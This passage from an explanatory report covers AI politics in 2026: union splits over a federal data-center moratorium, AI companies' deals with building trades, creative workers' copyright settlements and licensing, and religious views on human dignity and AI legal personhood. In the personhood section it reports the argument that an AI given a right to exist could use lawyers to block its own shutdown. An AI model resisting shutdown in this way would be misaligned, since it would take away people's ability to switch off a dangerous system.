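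These interests conflicted over the data center bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026. The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so as written the ban would also stop work on half-built sites.

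The moratorium would end only when Congress had met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release.
- New policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth of AI companies with the public.
- New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
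- Affected communities could reject a data center.
- Data centers would have to create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole building project.

The final condition is close to what the building trades want, but they would get it only after a halt of unknown length. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers without construction are "basically on unemployment until their unemployment runs out". A promise of excellent jobs after Congress agrees on how to regulate AI would do little to help an apprentice pay rent during the halt.

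The main organizations had taken these positions by December 2026:

| Organization | Latest stated position | When |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses the bill | April |
| University professors (AAUP) | Endorses the bill | Spring |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown; no formal endorsement | June |
| Government employees (AFSCME) | Affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums | August |
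| American Federation of Teachers | No moratorium; defers to the AFL-CIO | May |
| AFL-CIO | Build with union labor, and make companies pay for energy and water | June |
| Electrical workers (IBEW) | Opposes any ban on construction | September |
| Plumbers and pipefitters (UA) | Opposes a moratorium | September |

Union support for the bill is weaker than photographs of labor leaders with Sanders suggest. About half a dozen stood with him in April when he called for the moratorium, but only the leaders from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly backed a slowdown. Arria counted the flight attendants among the bill's supporters in August, although their union had not formally endorsed it as of June. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, also attended the April event but later told reporters, "We did not call for the moratorium." The AAUP, which is affiliated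 with her federation, did call for it.

The AFL-CIO has tried to keep the unions together. At its June convention in Minneapolis, delegates passed a resolution demanding union labor on data centers, fair payment for energy and water, and limits on employers' use of AI. It did not call for a moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, argued in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and work out how AI was affecting each of them.

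Liz Shuler, the federation's president, calls the choice between workers and communities a false one. The AAUP also rejects a "false choice" between union jobs and democratic oversight, and concludes that unions should back the moratorium. Both are right that a data center could have good jobs and strict rules. They differ over what should happen until the rules exist, and that choice is real because electricians can't build data centers during a moratorium.

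A federation can avoid this problem by focusing on how employers use AI. In 2024, Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law that would make employers consult unions before introducing high-risk AI and let workers request human review of important decisions. Such a law would help nurses without hurting the electricians who build data centers. The AFL-CIO is taking a similar approach in state legislatures, pushing for limits on surveillance of workers and for human oversight of health care decisions.

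The bill has little immediate chance of passing, but its support now extends beyond a few people on the left of the Democratic Party. More than 500 groups from 47 states called for a national moratorium in June, according to Food & Water Watch (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version that month with nine cosponsors. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then endorsed a nationwide moratorium. The plumbers' union complained in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that he had "blindsided allies and opponents alike", and its president, Mark McManus, responded with a letter. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, so Pallone's opinion matters more than it did in the summer.

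### Deals with AI companies

The companies had begun seeking support from the building trades before the bill existed. On March 11, OpenAI and NABTU (2026) announced an agreement to support union careers and apprenticeships in AI construction, and committed to "constructive engagement" on public policy and "project entitlement" (official permission to build). The unions were therefore offering political help as well as labor. "It's helpful to have us in the room," NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law about dealing with communities.

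GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth* puts OpenAI's cash contribution at $1.5 million for training and recruitment. That is less than 0.1% of the more than $2.5 billion that NABTU's unions and their contractors spend on training each year, so it is unlikely to have won the support of 3 million workers. The construction contracts are worth far more to them. OpenAI also needs the unions, since it estimates that its plans require about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist.

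Other companies followed. In April, Microsoft and NABTU offered millions of craft workers free AI courses, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). The investment company BlackRock agreed to connect the unions' members with its data center and energy projects, and has a separate $100 million program for skilled trades, according to 10/12 Industry Report. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program that trains electricians.

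The American Infrastructure Alliance turned these separate deals into a political campaign. It started on September 28, 2026, and its launch announcement (2026) describes it as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on the subject. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, lists its backers:

- **Companies:** OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the private equity firm Blackstone, and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns.
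- **Unions:** the electrical workers, the plumbers and pipefitters, the sheet metal and transportation workers, the iron workers, and the insulators.

Nichols describes the budget only as "multimillion-dollar". The first campaigns are in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The alliance plans to work with state and local officials in 2027 on standards for data centers, and hopes that in return they will not impose moratoriums. Its unions are supposed to have their members persuade those officials that companies can build responsibly.

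They will have trouble. In the alliance's own poll, 67% of Ohioans viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Favorable opinions outnumbered unfavorable ones when the pollsters described data centers that pledged to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and generate tax revenue, but many opponents don't believe such pledges. In Texas, the alliance ran an advertisement appealing to Governor Greg Abbott, who had halted approvals of new data centers in August. The state has since elected Gina Hinojosa, who wants a statewide moratorium.

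### What the building trades get out of it, and what critics say

McManus knows that people accuse unions of allying with the richest companies in the world. He told AP that if his union refused to build data centers, they "would still be getting built". His members work on over 90% of American data center projects, a share the union has in few other industries. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades, thinks communities should ask developers to change a project or give money to schools instead of simply refusing.

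McManus has a point about refusing the work, because non-union contractors do roughly two-thirds of commercial construction and would take over some of what a union refused. Still, a union with people on nine out of ten projects could cause long delays during a labor shortage. The Sanders bill would stop the non-union contractors too, so McManus's point isn't an argument against it. The better argument against the bill is that union members would lose work they need.

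Critics object more to what the unions do to protect the jobs than to the jobs themselves. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, has struggled to win her colleagues' support for a bill to regulate data centers because it competes with a weaker one that unions favor. Building trades unions also opposed standards in Illinois that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, and they fought to keep a sales tax exemption in Virginia. The alliance's members may sincerely want standards, but its calls for them are harder to trust because some of its members have opposed rules that would be expensive for developers.

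Local meetings have also strained relations between unions and residents who could be their allies. In Joliet, Illinois, resident Alicia Morales complained that union members had "bullied a lot of people" on their way in. At a meeting in Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked the city council for being "the adults in the room" and said that most of the people there didn't understand taxes or business.

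Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI puts construction unions in a strong position to make demands of the companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. They could join forces with the opponents of data centers. This seems plausible while companies are so short of workers, and a deal could build on demands the two sides already share. The Sanders bill, the AFL-CIO resolution and AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) resolution all call for good labor standards on construction sites. By December, Labor Notes thought the construction unions were moving slowly toward compromise. But the two sides would have to agree on whether building continues during negotiations, and the IBEW has so far refused to consider stopping.

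The teachers' federation also has an arrangement with AI companies, though its members won't build anything. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million, about $12 per member, to an academy in which the federation trains teachers to use AI. The federation's leader, Weingarten, has declined to back the moratorium. The money may have influenced that decision, but a simpler explanation is that the federation usually stays close to the AFL-CIO. She also continues to attack the industry in public. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, she says she wants a human being in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Still, when a union accepts a company's money, its members have a fair reason to check what it does next.

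### The labor left and AI safety advocates

Many people on the labor left are among the strongest supporters of stopping data centers but have little patience for AI safety advocates. Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, told Understanding AI that many in the labor movement regard AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance. Safety advocates think it matters a great deal that AI is becoming more capable, but to much of the labor left that sounds like advertising.

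A union can consistently call AI overhyped and fear that it will take people's jobs. A hospital can replace a nurse with software that does the job worse if the software is cheaper and the hospital isn't held responsible for the results. National Nurses United alleges essentially this, arguing that AI is "nowhere near" matching nurses' judgment and that managers are installing it anyway.

Arguing that AI can't do members' work is risky because AI keeps improving. The AAUP, for example, calls AI's fabrications "inherent" and "unfixable". A union that relies on such limits will need another argument when AI overcomes them. Contracts that require a nurse to make the clinical decision avoid this problem because they would still apply if the software were better than the nurse. The unions will probably have to face the harder question of whether patients would want such a contract in that case.

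Sanders has tried to unite the two camps by putting their fears in the same bill. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity, and several chief executives' forecasts of mass unemployment. Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". This is one well-placed journalist's impression, and it doesn't seem to apply to every union. The nurses' fact sheet repeats the bill's phrase about threats to "the future of humanity", and the AAUP backed a pause to protect "local communities and humanity".

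In March, Sanders's office (2026) listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. When the House version came out in June, Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) used nearly the same list but replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability." The change could be an accident of drafting, and Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm" of AI. But someone trying not to put off people who find extinction talk silly would make the same edit.

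The two camps have also spent money and effort against each other in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning) led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Foushee, who won narrowly in March. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener wrote California's best-known AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The actors' union had endorsed the bill, so Wiener was not an opponent of labor.

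These races don't prove that the camps disagree about AI. Sanders's supporters also choose candidates for their views on health care, taxes and much else, and a safety group may prefer an incumbent who is willing to talk to it. But a volunteer whose candidate has just lost after a safety group spent money against them is unlikely to care much that the two sides may agree about AI.

They can still sign the same letter. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (May 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the teachers, AFSCME and several other unions as signatories alongside the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson leads. They asked Congress for minimum worker protections that states could strengthen. The letter mentions neither extinction nor data centers, which must have made it easier to sign.

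Water is a more awkward subject. The nurses complain of data centers' "massive" water consumption, and AFSCME's resolution lists water first among the harms. Many safety advocates rightly think the national problem is greatly exaggerated. But AFSCME has a narrower point, because its members work for the local utilities that would have to supply a large new customer, and a small town may not have the pipes or treatment plants to do so. A safety advocate could support AFSCME on this point without claiming that AI is using up the country's water.

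The two camps could agree more easily on electricity costs. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrading the grid on to all their customers. Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission for the first time in over 20 years after promising lower rates. The Sanders bill would forbid new data centers from raising household bills, and the AFL-CIO wants companies to pay their share of energy costs. The American Infrastructure Alliance found in its own polling that people view data centers more favorably when companies promise to keep power cheap. An electrician and a safety advocate could both support making the companies pay, though they would still disagree about whether to build the data centers.

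## Creative workers, copyright and consent

AI companies trained their models on the work of writers, musicians and illustrators, mostly without asking or paying them. Creative workers can therefore accuse a company of taking their property, a legal claim that nurses and drivers lack. This also leads them to seek what courts and contracts can provide, mostly money and a requirement that companies ask permission.

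### Training, replicas and replacement

To train a model, a company copies a huge number of works and adjusts the model to better predict or reproduce them. The Writers Guild's magazine, Written By, calls this "mass theft". American AI companies reply that training is fair use, a legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In January 2023, three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued companies behind AI image generators over such training. Illustrators are in a weak position because copyright protects a particular picture but not its style, which is often what a client wants. Songwriters have a similar difficulty. Michelle Lewis, who runs the nonprofit Songwriters of North America, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026) that anyone can recognize Beyoncé's voice, while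 songwriting is "so much harder to sue" over.

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real person's voice, face or body. Artists who object to replicas want control over their identity, regardless of who owns their recordings. Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued Suno, whose software makes whole songs from text prompts, for letting users evoke particular artists without their consent. Suno disputes the claims.

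AI could replace creative workers without using their work unlawfully or copying their likeness. Damon Krukowski of United Musicians & Allied Workers thinks the big record labels are "envisioning an industry without artists who can push back." A model trained entirely on licensed music could still bring that about, so paying artists for training data wouldn't settle this complaint.

### What the Hollywood unions won

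The writers' and actors' unions both won restrictions on AI through their 2023 strikes, and they bargained again in 2026. The table takes the 2023 terms from Understanding AI's account and the new terms from the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (the MBA is the guild's main contract) and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. A "synthetic performer" is an AI-generated character that does not copy one particular actor.

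| | Won in 2023 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Studios can't replace writers with generative AI or make them rewrite AI-generated scripts, which would pay less than original work. Writers may use AI if the company agrees. | Studios must notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the license, including pay. |
| Actors | Actors control whether studios make digital replicas of them, and studios must pay for replicas. | Producers need an "articulable business reason" to scan an actor and can't use replicas to replace strikers. They state that they don't intend to put synthetic performers in human roles unless this adds "significant additional value". |

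The writers' new clause is weak because it lets the guild request a discussion but doesn't require the studio to pay anything. The guild can't withhold the scripts either, because the studios own the copyright. The guild's negotiators were more worried about their health fund, for which they won a projected $280 million in new money from the companies. Over 90% of the writers who voted approved the contract, as the guild announced in *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026).

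The actors did better. Their deal bans studios from using replicas during a strike, which protects the actors' power to bargain over everything else, because a studio that could finish a film with replicas would have much less reason to settle. The clause on synthetic performers is looser, since it describes what producers intend, and they could argue for a long time about what counts as value. According to Screen Daily, 91.4% of voting members approved the deal.

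Both contracts last four years, which is a long time given how fast AI changes. After the 2023 strike, the writers' guild met with every major studio and found no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI, but the new contract has to protect writers until May 2030. It also binds only the studios, so an AI company can still sell the public a tool for making films without writers or actors.

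In December 2025 the British actors' union, Equity, was asking thousands of performers whether they would refuse to be scanned on set without adequate protection, according to BroadwayWorld's *Equity Responds To Disney's $1B OpenAI Deal Calling For Stronger AI Protections* (2025).

### Who received Anthropic's $1.5 billion

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic would have to stand trial for downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in American history.

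The settlement covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That amount is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the books. The first payments went out in November. The novelist Courtney Milan, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), put them at about $2,200 per book, or roughly 70% of the total, with the rest due in early 2027.

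A book's author may receive much less than that, because the money goes to whoever holds the rights. Under the revised plan described in Publishers Weekly (2025), the usual split for novels and other trade books is half to the author and half to the publisher. Textbook authors receive only 10% to 15%, according to NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*. The novelist April Henry has 22 books in the settlement, which at $3,000 each would come to $66,000, but she expects $20,000 or a little more. She also complained that HarperCollins had claimed part of the payment for her first novel, although the rights had returned to her in 2007. Another author, Amy Lupold Bair, said her publisher wanted to cut her half to 10%.

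Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, blames poor record-keeping for many of these disputes and doesn't think publishers are trying to cheat anyone. Poor record-keeping may well explain Henry's case, but it is unlikely to explain why a publisher would ask for 90%. By contrast, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, gave its authors its whole share after some of them lobbied for it, according to Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026).

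According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the lawyers asked for $187.5 million and received about $101.56 million, which left more for the rights holders.

In the 54 objections and comments, a few authors made requests that were not about money: to delete Anthropic's models, to make Claude credit its sources and to forbid training on scanned books. The judge found that these went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it told the court that it had not used any of them to train a model it has sold, so Claude is unaffected. The authors kept their right to sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic does in future. Moreno (2026) reported in *Self-Help Gurus Say Anthropic, Meta Helped Themselves To IP* that the copyright owner of the "Don't Sweat the Small Stuff"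 books brought a new case against Anthropic and Meta in November 2026.

### Licenses that artists didn't negotiate

Disney announced a three-year deal with OpenAI in December 2025 that would let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make clips with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal involved stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) instead of a cash licensing fee. The Writers Guild protested that Disney "appears to sanction its theft of our work" (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal*, 2025).

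OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and its partnership with Disney collapsed before any money changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026). The warrants in the deal would have given Disney a stake in OpenAI's success, because warrants are worth more when a company's shares rise. A screenwriter whose work made the characters famous would have had no such stake unless Disney chose to share it.

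The record labels Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music company Suno and its rival Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Suno had to shut down its original model and build a new one with licensed music, as Axios reported in *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). The labels got a model withdrawn, which the writers who sued Anthropic did not, but they also got a share in its replacement. Suno released the new model in September 2026 with music from Warner and two other companies.

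The companies promise that artists can choose whether to take part and will be paid if they do. They haven't disclosed how much they will pay or how many artists have agreed. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, conceded that an artist's existing contract with a label would have "some say in what an artist can and can't do." Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings, have even less control. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June, alleging that the labels had licensed its members' performances without paying them. In its amended complaint, the union accuses the labels of breaching their union contract, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The labels deny wrongdoing and argue that the deals help artists.

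Universal is still suing Suno while licensing music to Udio, so it evidently objects to Suno's terms rather than to AI music itself. Many musicians do object to AI music itself, and they can't count on their label to represent them on this.

### Licensing income and a halt to training

A license makes training lawful, consent lets artists refuse to have their work used, and payment gives artists who take part a share of the proceeds. All of these remedies allow AI development to continue, and licensing gives the people who receive the money a reason to want more of it. If governments halted all AI training, the market for training licenses would end too.

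The conflict between creative workers and safety advocates is real but limited. Settlement money compensates authors for something Anthropic has already done, so the company would still owe the last installment if it never trained another model. Most safety advocates also don't want to halt all training. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop Suno from selling songs, so a songwriter could support the ban while collecting royalties from Suno. Publishers that license text to the developers of the largest models would have the most to lose.

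A halt would also do less for artists than they might hope. Image generators already exist, and an illustrator who has lost clients to them wouldn't get those clients back if OpenAI stopped training more powerful models.

Some artists don't want licensing income at all. "Nobody asked for this. We like our job," Lewis said. It is hard to tell from the Anthropic case how common this feeling is. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 books, but authors who accepted $1,500 may still wish the company didn't exist. Others may have left because they hoped to win more in court.

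### Copyright and China

Copyright also sets artists against people who worry about losing to China. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to protect training as fair use, warning that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to Chinese developers with unrestricted access to data. In July, President Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every book and article, and that China wasn't doing so. More than 400 people in film and music had already signed a letter opposing this kind of exemption from copyright.

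The argument has some force, since an American author would struggle to collect from a lab in China. But under Alsup's ruling, which other judges don't have to follow, an American company can train on any book it buys, so complying with the law may cost little more than the book. Even the settlement was affordable for Anthropic, which raised about $93.5 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026, more than 60 times what it owes the rights holders.

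Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a better case for worrying about strict rules. A university or small company couldn't pay $1.5 billion, and if licenses were mandatory, the large companies that artists distrust might be the only ones left developing models. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, though some artists would see that as letting those developers steal their work.

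### Artists and AI safety

Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about AI's dangers, so its record on books is awkward for the safety movement. In Fortune (2026), its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, welcomed the court case as a landmark showing that "training AI on books is fair use". An author who hears the company's chief executive call for caution on behalf of humanity may wonder why the company didn't pay for the books. The piracy is relevant to how far an AI company can be trusted to police itself, though not to whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

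The safety movement also gives artists' complaints a low priority. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, refuse to campaign against AI art, which does nothing to help an illustrator losing work. Writers have found closer allies elsewhere. The Writers Guild of America East joined privacy groups, unions and the AI Now Institute in calling for a "People's Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's AI agenda.

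The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's California safety bill, in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow plans to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that caused mass casualties. It did not address training data or digital replicas, so the union was supporting another group's demand. More than 120 entertainment figures, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, also urged Governor Newsom to sign it.

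That September Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had sought on digital replicas, one protecting living performers and the other dead ones. Less than two weeks later he vetoed SB 1047. The replica laws gave actors what they most needed from the state but gave the safety advocates nothing. The union had good reasons to want these laws, and nothing suggests that Newsom signed them to compensate it for the veto.

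## Religious groups, human dignity and legal personhood for AI

Actors have sought legal control over digital copies of themselves. Many religious leaders object more broadly to the idea that a machine could take a human being's place in a marriage, a congregation or a court. Their beliefs about what a human being is raise the question of whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a person. People who otherwise want similar limits on AI disagree about this.

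### What religious bodies have said

Christian statements on AI usually start from the passage in Genesis in which God makes human beings in his own image. Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, declared in a June 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". On this view, losing a job to software does not reduce a worker's dignity. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), draws a political lesson from the same passage. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) argues that ancient kings used the image of God to justify their power and that Genesis extended that dignity to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike.

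Pope Leo XIV puts more weight on work. He took his name partly from Leo XIII, who led the Catholic Church during the Industrial Revolution, and within weeks of his election in May 2025 he was speaking of "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. In his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, he urged the world to "disarm" AI. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference, describes Christianity's most original contribution as the conviction that people are always more than their achievements, their data or any technical simulation of them. Under Pope Francis, the Vatican's January 2025 note *Antiqua et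 Nova* had also warned that putting something made by human hands in God's place is idolatry.

Southern Baptist leaders have written mostly about AI in ministry. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) allows pastors to use AI for research and drafting if they are open about it, but rules out using it to replace counseling, mentoring or personal discipleship. The signatories, who include the heads of the denomination's six seminaries, say that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and that nobody should blur the line between humanity and machine.

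Religious groups usually blame users as well as companies. The Southern Baptist delegates criticized technology built merely for profit and efficiency, to the detriment of human dignity. They also held that only humans bear moral responsibility for how they develop and use it. That responsibility extends to a pastor who passes off a generated sermon as his own. Kim thinks the market by itself won't protect children, truth or dignity. Unions and ethics scholars would agree with him, but they discuss users' faults much less.

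Some groups' demands are much more specific than others'. The Southern Baptists asked leaders for "the utmost care and discernment", which is hard to enforce. In the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), several Catholic bishops asked Congress for a regulatory framework. The National Association of Evangelicals has been more concrete. It lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. It also welcomed a law that makes platforms remove sexual images posted without consent, and joined other faith groups in asking for chatbots that don't reinforce self-harm or addiction.

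Muslim jurists have taken a more permissive starting point. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of scholars that belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default, subject to six conditions. Among other things, AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, and not insult religions or threaten anyone's security. The academy left open whether Islamic law could grant AI legal personality and recommended a study of the question. Most Muslim scholars who have examined it reject the idea because AI lacks the capacity to bear rights and duties.

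Some of these leaders also work together. Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome in October 2025 that AI must remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. A multifaith meeting in Athens reaffirmed the statement in May 2026. Its five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. Few AI companies would object to any of these in principle, so the agreement hasn't yet been tested in a dispute over a particular law.

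### The objection to transhumanism

Transhumanists hope to use technology to greatly extend life, raise intelligence or merge minds with machines. Many Christians accept medicine, and the Southern Baptist delegates expected machines to surpass people at some tasks, but they object to transhumanism for deeper reasons.

If human worth comes from God and not from ability, then making someone cleverer can't make them worth more. A society that ranks people by ability endangers the least able. The Brentwood signatories insist that all people are infinitely valuable whatever their abilities or stage of development, and say they "happily embrace our God-ordained limits". Transhumanists regard many of those limits as defects to repair. The two groups could agree on every fact about a brain implant and still disagree about whether healthy people should want one.

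This matters to AI safety advocates because their tradition developed alongside transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to establish the field, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, has proposed using biotechnology to make some people smarter so that they can work out how to build AI safely. A religious believer could support the ban but be appalled by the alternative. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate, condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Almost anyone can oppose replacing humanity, but some of the safety movement's own founders are among those who would alter it.

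Some believers may also find warnings of extinction hard to accept. The Southern Baptist delegates affirmed that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way". Someone who takes that literally may doubt that AI could end it first. But the belief doesn't have to make people complacent, since the same delegates asked for strict care. The National Association of Evangelicals has quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk with approval and warned that superintelligence is outpacing theology and policy. It also invited Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, onto its podcast. Religious leaders and safety advocates have so far kept the dispute over transhumanism mostly in the background by campaigning against machines that nobody can control, which both groups fear.

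### What legal personhood would mean

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Human beings are natural persons and have rights because of what they are. Corporations are juristic persons, and can own property, sign contracts and appear in court although nobody thinks they have feelings. A government could likewise make an AI system a juristic person without believing that it is conscious, but people arguing about AI often treat the two kinds of legal person as the same.

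In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed a letter against the idea, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts.

In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and run, with human shareholders allowed but not required. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes his subsequent exchange with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari argued that personhood would give AI broad access to the financial and political system and leave no human to hold accountable, since a machine has no reason to fear prison. Milei replied that personhood would make AI agents subject to the law, so the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

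Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives a good reason to doubt Milei's reply. According to *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026), he treats personhood as a grant of limited liability, meaning that owners can lose only what they put into a company. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so a business with $10 million could split itself into 1,000 AI companies with $10,000 each. If one of them causes a $1 million accident, the victim can collect only $10,000. A regulator can dissolve that company, but the owner still has 999 others and can create another.

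Zucca adds that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Such harm would be hard to insure, because insurance relies on pooling risks that rarely occur together. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the harm but bears only a small part of the cost under current rules. A country could try to fix this by making developers pay, but then it is unclear what personhood for the AI would add.

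### The case for a ban

The Pro-Human AI Declaration says that AI must never act as a "liability shield" for the people who deploy it. It also says that governments must not grant AI systems legal personhood and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". This last demand is surprising in a document that so many religious leaders endorsed, because it implies that a machine could deserve personhood. The Brentwood signatories would presumably deny that any company could build such a machine.

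Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have given another reason to oppose rights for AI, which is that humans may need to switch off a dangerous system. If the system had a right to exist, its lawyers could ask a court to block the shutdown.

*The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, makes the longest case for refusing personhood. They don't rule out artificial consciousness but argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They also argue that even a conscious model would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems behave like swarms. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once and delete most of them an hour later. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could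 win an election.

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it.

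Cody Maynard, the Republican who proposed Oklahoma's bill, wants AI to have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he mentioned people trying to marry AI companions but talked mostly about companies. He fears that the maker of a self-driving car will blame the software for a crash, or that a chatbot company will do the same after a child's suicide. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, shares the concern about blame. She announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

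### The case against closing the question

AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems could have interests, such as in not suffering, and what people would owe them if they did. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain". Researchers who share that uncertainty object to laws that decide the question of personhood for every future system, though they mostly don't claim that today's chatbots are persons.

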